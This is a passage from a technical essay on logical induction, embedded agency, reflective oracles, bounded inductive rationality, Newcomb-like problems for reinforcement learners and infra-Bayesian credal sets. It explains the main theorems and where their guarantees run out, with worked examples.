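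Some sentences never get a proof or a disproof, so their shares never pay out. The theory therefore values a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*, which is any assignment of true and false to sentences that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in $D_n$ true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. If the deductive process later publishes "φ or ψ", each plausible world makes at least one of them true, so the holdings are worth at least 10 dollars in each, even if neither φ nor ψ ever gets a proof.

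Let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, and let $W(\cdot)$ be their value in world $W$. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

$$\Bigl\{\, W\Bigl(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Bigr) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ plausible on day } n \Bigr\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, it risks a limited amount and its possible winnings have no limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than 5 dollars at risk, and from then on its guaranteed profit grows by 50 cents a day.

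A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. This requirement is much weaker than that for an ideal agent, which must avoid every Dutch book, however hard it is to find. A logical inductor can lose without limit to a trader that needs more than polynomial time. It can also lose a million dollars to an efficient trader, as long as its total losses to that trader stay bounded.

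### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one for any deductive process. The construction must guard against infinitely many traders. Each trader's trades can depend on the day's prices, so the construction must choose prices that account for the trades they would prompt.

The algorithm starts from a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial, which includes every efficient trader. On day $n$ it runs each of the first $n$ programs for as many steps as its polynomial allows. A program that hasn't produced a valid strategy by then trades nothing.

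The algorithm then gives each trader a budget, because one trader's losses could otherwise cancel out the winnings of all the others. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on, and scales down any trade that could cost a copy more than its budget in some plausible world.

Next it combines all the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$. The most that the combination can lose is

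$$\sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2 \text{ dollars}.$$

If any efficient trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings and loses at most 2 dollars on everything else. So the algorithm only has to find prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

Write $T(V)[\varphi]$ for the number of shares of φ that the combined trader would buy at prices $V$, with a negative number for sales. Consider the adjustment

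$$V(\varphi) \;\mapsto\; \max\bigl(0,\ \min\bigl(1,\ V(\varphi) + T(V)[\varphi]\bigr)\bigr),$$

which raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. Because strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. If the trader wants $0.8 - p$ shares at price $p$, for example, this happens at 80 cents, where it doesn't trade. If it would buy at any price, it happens at one dollar, where buying can't bring a profit. In general, at a fixed point the trader buys only at one dollar and sells only at zero, so it gains nothing in any world.

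The algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. These gains add up to less than one dollar over all days, so the combined trader doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

Each day's search eventually ends, but how long it takes depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers, which Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify. They call the running time abysmal and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. Allowing only faster traders, such as those that run in quadratic time, would speed up the algorithm but leave more mispricing uncorrected.

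They also proved a limit on how quickly any logical inductor can converge. Suppose a computable function $f(\varphi, \varepsilon)$ gave, for every theorem φ, a deadline after which its price stays above $1 - \varepsilon$. Then a program could decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof and one for a day after the deadline on which the price is too low. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. But no program can decide provability for every sentence, so no such function exists. The argument does not rule out computable deadlines for narrower classes of sentences.

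### Remote digits of π

Savage complained that his own theory would require a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute that digit. A logical inductor can set a sensible price before the digit is computed. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "digit number $A(n,n)$ of π is a 7", where $A$ is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that nobody could write out all the digits of $A(4,4)$. The sentence $\varphi_n$ is short, so a trader can write it down on day $n$, but the deductive process may take an astronomically long time to settle it.

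Suppose these digits are unpredictable in the sense that whenever an efficient rule selects infinitely many sentences from the list, the proportion of true sentences among its selections approaches one tenth. This includes rules that use the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that $P_n(\varphi_n)$ then approaches 0.1.

To see why, suppose the day's sentence costs 7 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader can buy on those days, limiting its risk by pausing whenever its unsettled shares add up to one. Its purchases follow an efficient rule, so in the long run a tenth of its shares pay a dollar. It earns at least 3 cents a share on average and can continue forever, so it exploits the market. If the price were too high on infinitely many days, a trader could exploit the market by selling shares instead.

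The 10 percent probability is temporary for any particular digit. Once the deductive process has settled $\varphi_n$, its price moves toward 0 or 1, while sentences later in the list still cost about 10 cents. The theorem assumes that the digits are unpredictable, and it doesn't determine the price of any one sentence on a given day.

### Other properties

Most of the other proofs work the same way, by showing that if the property failed, some trader could make unlimited profits. For instance, the price of each sentence converges because a trader could otherwise keep buying it at low prices and selling it at high ones. The limiting prices are coherent probabilities, equal to 1 for theorems and 0 for sentences that the axioms refute. For sentences that the axioms leave undecided, they lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence fell toward zero, a trader could buy one share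 at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on. It would spend at most one dollar, but the value of its holdings would grow without limit in a world where the sentence is true.

Convergence on theorems alone is easy. A reasoner that gives every sentence a price of 0 until a proof is found, and 1 afterwards, also ends up certain of every theorem. Logical inductors have a more impressive property, called *timely learning*. Suppose that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that the axioms don't prove this in general. It can still be proved for each input $n$ separately, by running the program. A logical inductor's price for the $n$th claim on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even if the program takes so long that the proof appears only millions of days later. The prices of the three possible outputs also eventually add up to about 1 before anyone knows which is correct.

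Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run, provided that the proportion of true sentences among those with similar prices converges. For example, about 80 percent of the sentences priced near 80 cents on the relevant day will then be true. But the proportion may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are all true if a remote digit of π assigned to that block is even, and all false if it is odd. If nobody can predict the digits, 50 percent is the right price for every sentence. But after the first four blocks, at least 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences have the same truth value, so the proportion of true ones is either at least 90 percent or at most 10 percent. Anyone who checked the reasoner's record at that point would wrongly conclude that its beliefs were poor.

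The theory also covers a reasoner's beliefs about its own beliefs. On day $n$, the probability a logical inductor assigns to a sentence is approximately the probability it expects to assign on a given later day. Roughly speaking, its probability for a sentence, given that it will later assign that sentence more than 95 percent, is at least 95 percent.

Self-reference complicates such trust. Consider a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. The sentence is true and worth buying if its price is below 80 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. As $n$ grows, the prices of such sentences approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be below it. This works only because trading strategies are continuous in the price. If a trader could buy at any price below 80 cents and sell at any other, the market would have no stable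 price.

The criterion does not specify which sentences are worth thinking about or how the reasoner should use its beliefs. Extending the theory from belief to choice took further work.

### How much the criterion rules out

The 2016 construction is one way to obtain prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Wentworth's *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* proves a converse, that every logical inductor, however it works inside, produces the same prices as some market containing all the efficient traders.

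The proof adds a trader, $M$, that always takes the other side of the other traders' trades. If the efficient traders' combined demand at prices $P$ is $T(P)$, then $M$'s demand is $-T(P)$, so the market clears at exactly the prices that the logical inductor assigned. With unlimited money, $M$ could do this at any prices, but traders in these markets have budgets, and $M$ loses whatever the others win. $M$ therefore goes bankrupt if the prices are exploitable. If they are not, the others' winnings have an upper bound, and $M$ can trade forever with a budget above that bound.

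This theorem resembles Savage's in that it shows the prices behave *as if* they came from a market, without showing that the reasoner contains one. It also leaves almost everything about $M$ open, which Wentworth calls "a huge degree of freedom". Predicting a logical inductor's prices from the theorem would require knowing $M$, but the proof defines $M$ from those prices.

Two logical inductors can in fact disagree forever. Let $P$ be any logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, and for each day $n$ let $\varphi_n$ be a sentence that is true exactly if $P_n(\varphi_n) < 1/2$. As with the 80-cent sentences, $P_n(\varphi_n)$ approaches 1/2. Now let $f(n)$ be the time it takes to compute $P_n(\varphi_n)$, and build a second market $P'$ with the same algorithm, but admit every trader that runs in time polynomial in $f(n)$. These include all the traders that run in time polynomial in $n$, so $P'$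 is a logical inductor too. But some of the new traders have enough time to compute $P_n(\varphi_n)$ and see whether $\varphi_n$ is true, and they drive its price in $P'$ toward 1 or 0. On large days the prices are therefore approximately:

| | $\varphi_n$ is true | $\varphi_n$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $P'$ | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of the two | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The two eventually agree about each sentence, once the deductive process has settled it, but each day there is a new sentence on which they differ by about 50 cents.

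The bottom row shows that their average is not a logical inductor. A trader with very little computing power can buy $\varphi_n$ whenever the price is near 75 cents and sell it whenever the price is near 25 cents. It earns about 25 cents each time, and its risk stays small if it waits for each sentence to be settled before trading again. This works because the trader can infer the stronger reasoner's knowledge from the average price, which doesn't fully account for that knowledge. Ideal agents don't have this problem, because the average of two coherent sets of credences is always coherent.

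The criterion also excludes some beliefs that seem better than a logical inductor's. If a reasoner somehow knew the limiting probabilities and posted them unchanged every day, they would be perfectly coherent, but a trader could still exploit them. Roughly, the trader goes through a list of sentences for which the axioms allow every combination of true and false, and buys shares in longer and longer conjunctions. At each step it adds either the next sentence or its negation, whichever makes the cheaper conjunction. Each share costs at most half as much as the one before, so the trader spends no more than a dollar. The axioms never refute the conjunctions, so there is always a plausible world in which every share pays. The definition of exploitation counts these hypothetical winnings even though the axioms never confirm them.

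### Any beliefs for any finite time

All of these results concern what happens as the number of days grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to zero. This is because a trader that exploited the altered market could be turned into one that exploits the original. Its program would contain the altered prices for the few days that changed, and the difference in what it paid on those days would be a fixed sum, which can't cancel an unlimited profit.

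It follows that for any finite table of prices, however unreasonable, some logical inductor starts with exactly that table. For example, one can replace the 2016 algorithm's prices for the first billion days, and the result is still a logical inductor. So no record of a network's probabilities for mathematical statements could refute the claim that they came from a logical inductor. Wentworth thought the theory mostly unhelpful for describing existing agents because they probably don't contain logical inductors. This theorem shows that even if they did, the criterion would not constrain their observable behavior.

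The 2016 algorithm itself is less permissive than the criterion. Its combined trader never gains as much as one dollar and never loses more than 2 dollars on all but one of its components. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$, so its winnings can never exceed

$$3 \cdot 2^{\,k+b} \text{ dollars}.$$

Like the bound on the coin learner's loss, this bound holds on every day, so a finite record could violate it. For the tenth trader on the list, with a budget of one dollar, the bound is 6,144 dollars. For the thousandth, it is more than $10^{301}$ dollars, which rules out nothing anyone could observe. A useful version would need much smaller constants for the patterns people care about, and would apply only to systems known to run something like this algorithm.

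### Later markets

Other researchers have changed what the traders bet on. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction depends on a fixed set of axioms, so it can't explain why a reasoner should trust those axioms. They also object that it doesn't use the relation between a general claim and its instances.

Checking a general claim among the first $t$ numbers and letting $t$ grow can give the wrong answer. For example, "some number is at least as large as every number" is false but holds in every finite range. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh treat a share in a claim as the right to play a game. The holder of "some number has property F" can exchange it for the claim that at least one number on a finite list of the holder's choice has F. The holder of "every number has property F" must accept in exchange the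 claim that all the numbers on a list chosen by an opponent have F. The game continues until anyone can check the remaining claim, and the share then pays a dollar if that claim is true and nothing if it is false. With "every number has a larger prime", the opponent names some numbers, and the holder wins by finding a larger prime for each.

Each trader in this market states a separate demand for each sentence, and that demand falls as the sentence's price rises, so the day's prices can be found without searching for a fixed point. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no trader in their class exploits the market, that prices converge, and that a sentence's price tends to 1 if some computable strategy always wins its game. A sentence can be true even if no such strategy exists, and they don't prove what its price converges to in that case. The convergence results again give no bound on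 how long convergence takes.

Abram Demski questions the use of classical logic. The 2016 construction values holdings only in worlds that obey the classical rules for "and", "or" and "not". It therefore assumes that a sentence and its negation are together worth a dollar, so it can't be used to argue for classical logic or for probabilities that add up in the classical way. Sam Eisenstat developed a version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to a dollar, though they do if we suppose that one of the two is true.

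In his own proposal, market logic, Demski starts with goods of any kind priced between zero and one dollar and asks which exchanges a market maker could always accept without risk. A certificate that pays if it rains is worth at least as much as one that pays only if it rains after a cloudy morning, so the market maker can always accept the first in exchange for the second. Demski treats these safe exchanges as logical implications and hopes to find out which logic they produce. The proposal is still a sketch and doesn't bound how long prices can remain unreasonable.

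## Theorems on agents inside their environment

Logical induction is a theory of belief, and a belief about a remote digit of π doesn't affect the digit. A choice, however, changes the world, and the agent and others may try to predict it before the agent makes it.

An *embedded agent* is part of the environment it reasons about, and smaller than it. Demski and Garrabrant sort the problems of such agents into four overlapping groups. Robust delegation is the problem of building, or becoming, a more capable agent that still pursues the original goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against it. The other two groups matter most for limited reasoners. One is about how to model a world that contains the modeler, and the other is about how to compare options when the agent may be able to work out which one it will take.

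An agent that compares its options can choose the worse one even in a trivial case. Suppose an agent may take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and knows its own program. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$ dollars, and if I take the 10, I get $y$ dollars". If it finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Consider the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get 0 dollars". If the agent proved this, it would take the 5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So a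 proof of the statement exists, and an agent with enough time finds it and takes the \$5.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent certain it won't take the 10 gives that action credence 0, so conditionalizing on the action means dividing by zero.

### The grain of truth problem

Modeling the world is especially hard when it contains other agents who are modeling it too. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin in every round. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 1 assumes that player 2 always shows the same side. His best strategy is then to show whatever she showed last. If she expects this, her best strategy is to switch sides every round, which he never considered. If he adds switching to the strategies he thinks she might use, his best strategy changes, and she may not have considered the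 new one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that if the players keep adding strategies one at a time, they may never reach a point where each has considered the other's best strategy.

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play in a repeated game comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium if every player is a Bayesian who gives some positive probability, a *grain of truth*, to the strategies the others actually use. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. A grain of truth is realizability applied to games. It is harder to achieve in games because the strategies that the players' beliefs must cover depend on those beliefs.

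Some small sets of strategies contain a best reply to any credences a player has over the set. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such set consists of the strategies that cooperate until some round $t$ or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. But a player who considers only these strategies can't learn to predict an opponent who forgives a defection.

The set of all programs is far richer, but a player who considers every program as a possible opponent leaves out any opponent who reasons as he does, because the best reply to a weighted mixture of all programs is generally not a program.

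### Reflective oracles

An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Giving the players an ordinary oracle only moves the problem, because the best reply to opponents who use it requires a stronger oracle, and so on without end. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that use that same oracle. A question names a program $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$. If $q$ is the probability that $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$, the oracle's answer is

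$$O(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if } q>p,\\ \text{no} & \text{if } q<p,\\ \text{either, possibly at random} & \text{if } q=p.\end{cases}$$

If $T$ might run forever, the oracle divides the missing probability between the two possible outputs.

The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answers "yes", the probability is 0, and if it always answers "no", the probability is 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, where either answer is allowed. A logical inductor handles sentences about its own prices similarly, by keeping each price close to the threshold at which the sentence switches between true and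 false.

With this oracle, a player can predict an opponent without simulating him. The player can find any probability to within a millionth by asking twenty questions, since each answer halves the remaining interval. To choose between two actions, the player asks which has the higher expected reward. If the expected rewards are equal, the oracle may pick an action at random.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such an oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the class. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to any computable repeated game that the players know. In matching pennies, the equilibrium requires random play, even though a Bayesian never has a reason to prefer a random choice to a fixed one. The oracle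 can supply this randomness when it breaks ties.

Players who don't know the game may never try an action they wrongly believe is disastrous. For this case, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were true. With this method, the probability that each player's strategy is within a given margin of a best reply tends to 1 in every computable game.

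These results rely on reflective oracles, which no program can compute. Some are limit computable, but a program that approximates one can't determine when its answers have stopped changing. The players must also share one oracle, which selects one of the ways their expectations could be consistent with each other. The theorem therefore assumes some of the coordination one might want it to explain.

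### Partial predictions and self-prediction

An agent smaller than its world can often predict only part of it. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a stream repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that the standard form of Solomonoff induction, the predictor inside AIXI, can fail to learn even this pattern.

Kusum (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that a predictor with a reflective oracle does learn it. The proof uses a hypothesis that repeats the previous bit at even positions and copies the predictor's own probabilities at odd ones. Although this hypothesis refers to the predictor, the oracle allows the predictor to include it among its own hypotheses, so the usual bound on a Bayesian learner's loss applies. The hypothesis and the predictor assign the same probabilities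 to the odd bits, so the bound limits the predictor's total loss on the even bits to the length of the hypothesis's description plus a constant. If this limit were 30 bits, the predictor could give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 30 times, however long the stream.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions. Each hypothesis is a program for a whole universe, which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter's variant of AIXI also predicts its own actions, but its hypotheses don't include universes that contain it. Giving the agent a reflective oracle adds those universes to its hypotheses. The paper also constructs an alternative oracle that answers questions only about the agent's own mixture of hypotheses. With this alternative, all agents must share the same prior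 and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

Such an agent treats its own action as evidence about the universe it is in. Suppose that two copies of one program play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that regards its choice as independent of everything else defects, because defecting gives it a better result whatever the other copy does. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects the other copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. The paper proves that a prior favoring short programs always creates some links between an agent's choice and the rest of its universe. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes only slightly more, while a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. The prior therefore gives the universe with two copies far more weight.

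The same reasoning can trap an agent in a policy. For any deterministic policy in any environment, there are initial beliefs that make the policy the agent's best response, because the agent would take any departure from it as evidence of living in a world with very low rewards. The agent never departs, so it never corrects the belief. An observer who doesn't know the agent's initial beliefs therefore can't rule out any deterministic behavior.

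### Hypotheses that make promises

No computer can run the agents in these theorems. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, proposed a standard that a computer can meet. They explain that simply maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities doesn't work, because it requires beliefs about what would happen if the agent took actions it won't take. Their theory uses only the rewards the agent actually receives.

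In each round $t$ the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, estimates its reward as $\alpha_t$ and receives $r_t$, both between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward $h_t$. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. One is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha_t-r_t)\ \le\ 0.$$

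The other applies to every hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must test such a hypothesis by following its recommendations in some set $M$ of rounds, and the hypothesis's record,

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

must tend to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects its promise. In other words, the agent may go on ignoring a better offer only if the hypothesis that makes it keeps breaking its promises.

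Suppose that one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it chooses the second. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to take and therefore that the other was better, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this contradiction. The hypothesis "take the first option and expect 0.5" is always correct, so its record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates are therefore at least 0.5. Since the agent doesn't overestimate in the long run, its average reward must be at least 0.5, which is possible only if it takes the first option almost always.

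Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so that it can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, no agent can meet the standard with only as much computing time as its hypotheses.

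It follows that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least some known amount, the agent will earn at least that amount on average in the long run. The agent will also learn to value an option at its average payoff if the payoff depends on remote digits of π that nobody with the agent's computing power can predict.

These results are again asymptotic. In the proof's example, hypothesis number $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends an option that always pays 0.5, the tenth recommends one that always pays 0.6, and no other hypothesis bids. The tenth must accumulate more than 0.5 before it can win an auction, which takes about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds. At a billion rounds per second, the agent would choose the worse option for about 90,000 years.

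In games, the criterion permits many outcomes. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.9 and the other gets nothing. Each player can therefore secure at least 0.3 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents that meet the criterion can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both more than 0.3 on average, including almost constant cooperation. For example, both might test defection only in the same rounds, so that each test yields 0.3 and the prediction that defecting will yield 0.9 always fails. The agents maximize only the current round's reward, so they don't cooperate out of fear of later retaliation. The theorem does rule out a long-run average below 0.3.

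### Newcomb's problem

In a problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box that contains \$1,000. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

If the predictor foresees each actual choice, a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take one box, because a hypothesis that recommends this and forecasts the million is always correct. But a predictor that has studied the agent's program may know only the probability of each choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how *value-based* reinforcement learning behaves in such cases. This common family of algorithms, which includes Q-learning, estimates each action's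 value from experience, usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally explores the others.

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes one box, and suppose that the predictor draws a sample from the agent's policy and fills the opaque box if the sample is "one box". The average rewards in dollars are then

$$q(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p, \qquad q(\text{two boxes}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000.$$

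Taking both boxes pays \$1,000 more than taking one, whatever $p$ is. But the policy's average payoff is $1{,}000 + 999{,}000\,p$, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, its limit is ratifiable. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually chooses only actions whose estimated values are at or near the maximum, and that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under that policy. If the limiting policy included an inferior action, that action's estimated value would eventually fall below the best one's, and the learner would stop choosing it. So a learner that settles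 on a policy in Newcomb's problem ends up with \$1,000 a round.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner settles on a policy. A learner that changes its policy gradually enough for its estimates to keep up sees the \$1,000 advantage at every step and drifts toward taking both boxes. Another learner might average past rewards and almost always take the action with the higher average. While it mostly takes one box, its rare experiments with two boxes earn about \$1,001,000 each, until two boxes has the higher average. It then switches, finds the opaque box empty and receives \$1,000. This lowers the two-box average below the one-box average, so the learner returns to one box. It needs about a thousand more successful experiments before it switches again. Such a learner collects the million most of the time, but its policy never converges.

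Convergence can also fail in other problems. In Death in Damascus, the agent must choose between two cities and avoid the one where Death expects to find it. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that nearly always picks its top-rated action can't follow that policy, so if it keeps exploring, its policy never converges. Bell and colleagues also prove that some problems prevent convergence even for learners that can randomize evenly.

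If the learner stops exploring, the theorem requires only that the actions it still takes be equally good, and always taking one box meets that requirement. The outcome also depends on the kind of predictor. If the predictor foresaw each actual choice, including exploratory ones, with 99 percent accuracy, taking one box would average \$990,000 and taking both would average \$11,000, so the same learning algorithm would learn to take one box.

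Bell and colleagues offer self-driving cars as a realistic case. If a car drove cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers wouldn't know which days, and caution would look good. Once drivers learn that the car is always cautious, they may cut it off, so the value of caution depends on the car's policy. One response is to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes this direction and implements an agent for Newcomb-like problems.

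### Which premises can anyone check?

The grain of truth theorems assume that an agent's initial beliefs cover the strategies of everyone it meets. Nobody can read those beliefs off a network's weights, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that any practical approximation with neural networks will probably violate this assumption. The standard for boundedly rational inductive agents does not depend on initial beliefs, but like the logical induction criterion, it permits any behavior for any finite length of time.

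The premises of Bell and colleagues' theorem are also about the limit, but they have a testable finite version. Suppose an engineer freezes a value-based network, tries each action many times while the environment responds to the frozen policy, and finds that every value estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true average. If the network takes the action with the highest estimate, that action is within $2\epsilon$ of the best one given its policy. In Newcomb's problem, a network whose estimates are all off by less than \$500 therefore can't favor one box. This constrains a network in the full sense, and it applies to a large network as much as to a table of values.

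It doesn't directly cover current language models, which engineers usually train with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions without necessarily estimating the value of each one, and Bell and colleagues leave them for future work. A short calculation suggests that they have the same weakness. Suppose that the only adjustable number in a policy is the log-odds of taking one box. On average, the basic policy-gradient update changes it in proportion to

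$$p(1-p)\bigl[q(\text{one box})-q(\text{two boxes})\bigr] = -1{,}000\,p(1-p),$$

which is a step toward two boxes. The true slope of the policy's average reward is $+999{,}000\,p(1-p)$, in the opposite direction. The update gets the sign wrong because it ignores the effect of the policy on what the predictor puts in the box. This gives only the average direction of a single step, and doesn't prove where a large network ends up.

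When a program checks a model's answers to mathematics problems, the reward for an answer doesn't depend on how likely the model was to give it, so the ratifiable policies are the optimal ones. Ratifiable and optimal policies can differ when users, competitors or other AI systems learn what a model tends to do and adjust to it.

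## Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice with incomplete hypotheses

An agent can rarely describe exactly an environment that adjusts to it, because the description would have to include the agent itself and everyone trying to predict the agent. Yet most guarantees about learning assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses matches the environment exactly. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, weakens that assumption. Its hypotheses describe only some features of the environment, and the agent plans for the worst environment consistent with each hypothesis.

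### How a learner fails when every hypothesis is false

The learner that considered only two biases for a fair coin never settled on either, and adding more hypotheses doesn't always help. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a learner that assumes it is watching tosses of a biased coin and initially considers every possible bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, its probability for another head is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If heads and tails alternate, this probability approaches one half, which is the best the learner can do with hypotheses of this kind.

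Now suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, with each run twice as long as the one before. At the end of a long run of heads, about two thirds of the tosses so far are heads. The learner therefore gives heads a probability of about 2/3 just as a longer run of tails begins, and it keeps giving heads the higher probability for the first third of that run. By the end of the run it gives tails about 2/3, just as the next run of heads begins. This cycle repeats, so the learner never improves, even though the pattern is simple.

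False hypotheses can also cost money. In another example from the same work, a powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and the agent thinks that each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. Omega asks one of them. The agent may decline to bet, or it may bet on an answer, winning \$1.10 if it is right and losing \$1 if it is wrong. An agent that thinks Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with the answers values each bet at 5 cents, so it bets. But suppose that Omega knows the answers, foresees the bets and asks a question that the agent will get wrong whenever there is one. The agent would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so on average it loses

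$$0.75 \times 1.00 - 0.25 \times 1.10 = 0.475 \text{ dollars per round.}$$

A Bayesian could add the hypothesis that Omega does exactly this, but it will still have left out other environments. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy argued that the problem is general because an agent can only work with hypotheses that it has the computing power to evaluate. A Bayesian agent is therefore certain that the world is computationally simple, which she called a "dogmatic belief" and said is false.

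### Hypotheses as sets of probabilities

Kosoy's main example is a stream of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis must assign probabilities to the odd bits too, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0. The agent keeps the whole set because averaging its members would yield a single distribution, with definite and probably wrong predictions about the odd bits.

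A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions, which means that it contains all the weighted averages and limits of its members. If the agent's credal set is $\kappa$, it values an option with payoff $f$ at the *worst-case expectation*

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\kappa}[f] = \min_{\mu \in \kappa} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f],$$

and chooses the option for which this is largest. Requiring the set to be closed and convex makes no difference to any choice, because adding averages and limits to a set doesn't change the minimum.

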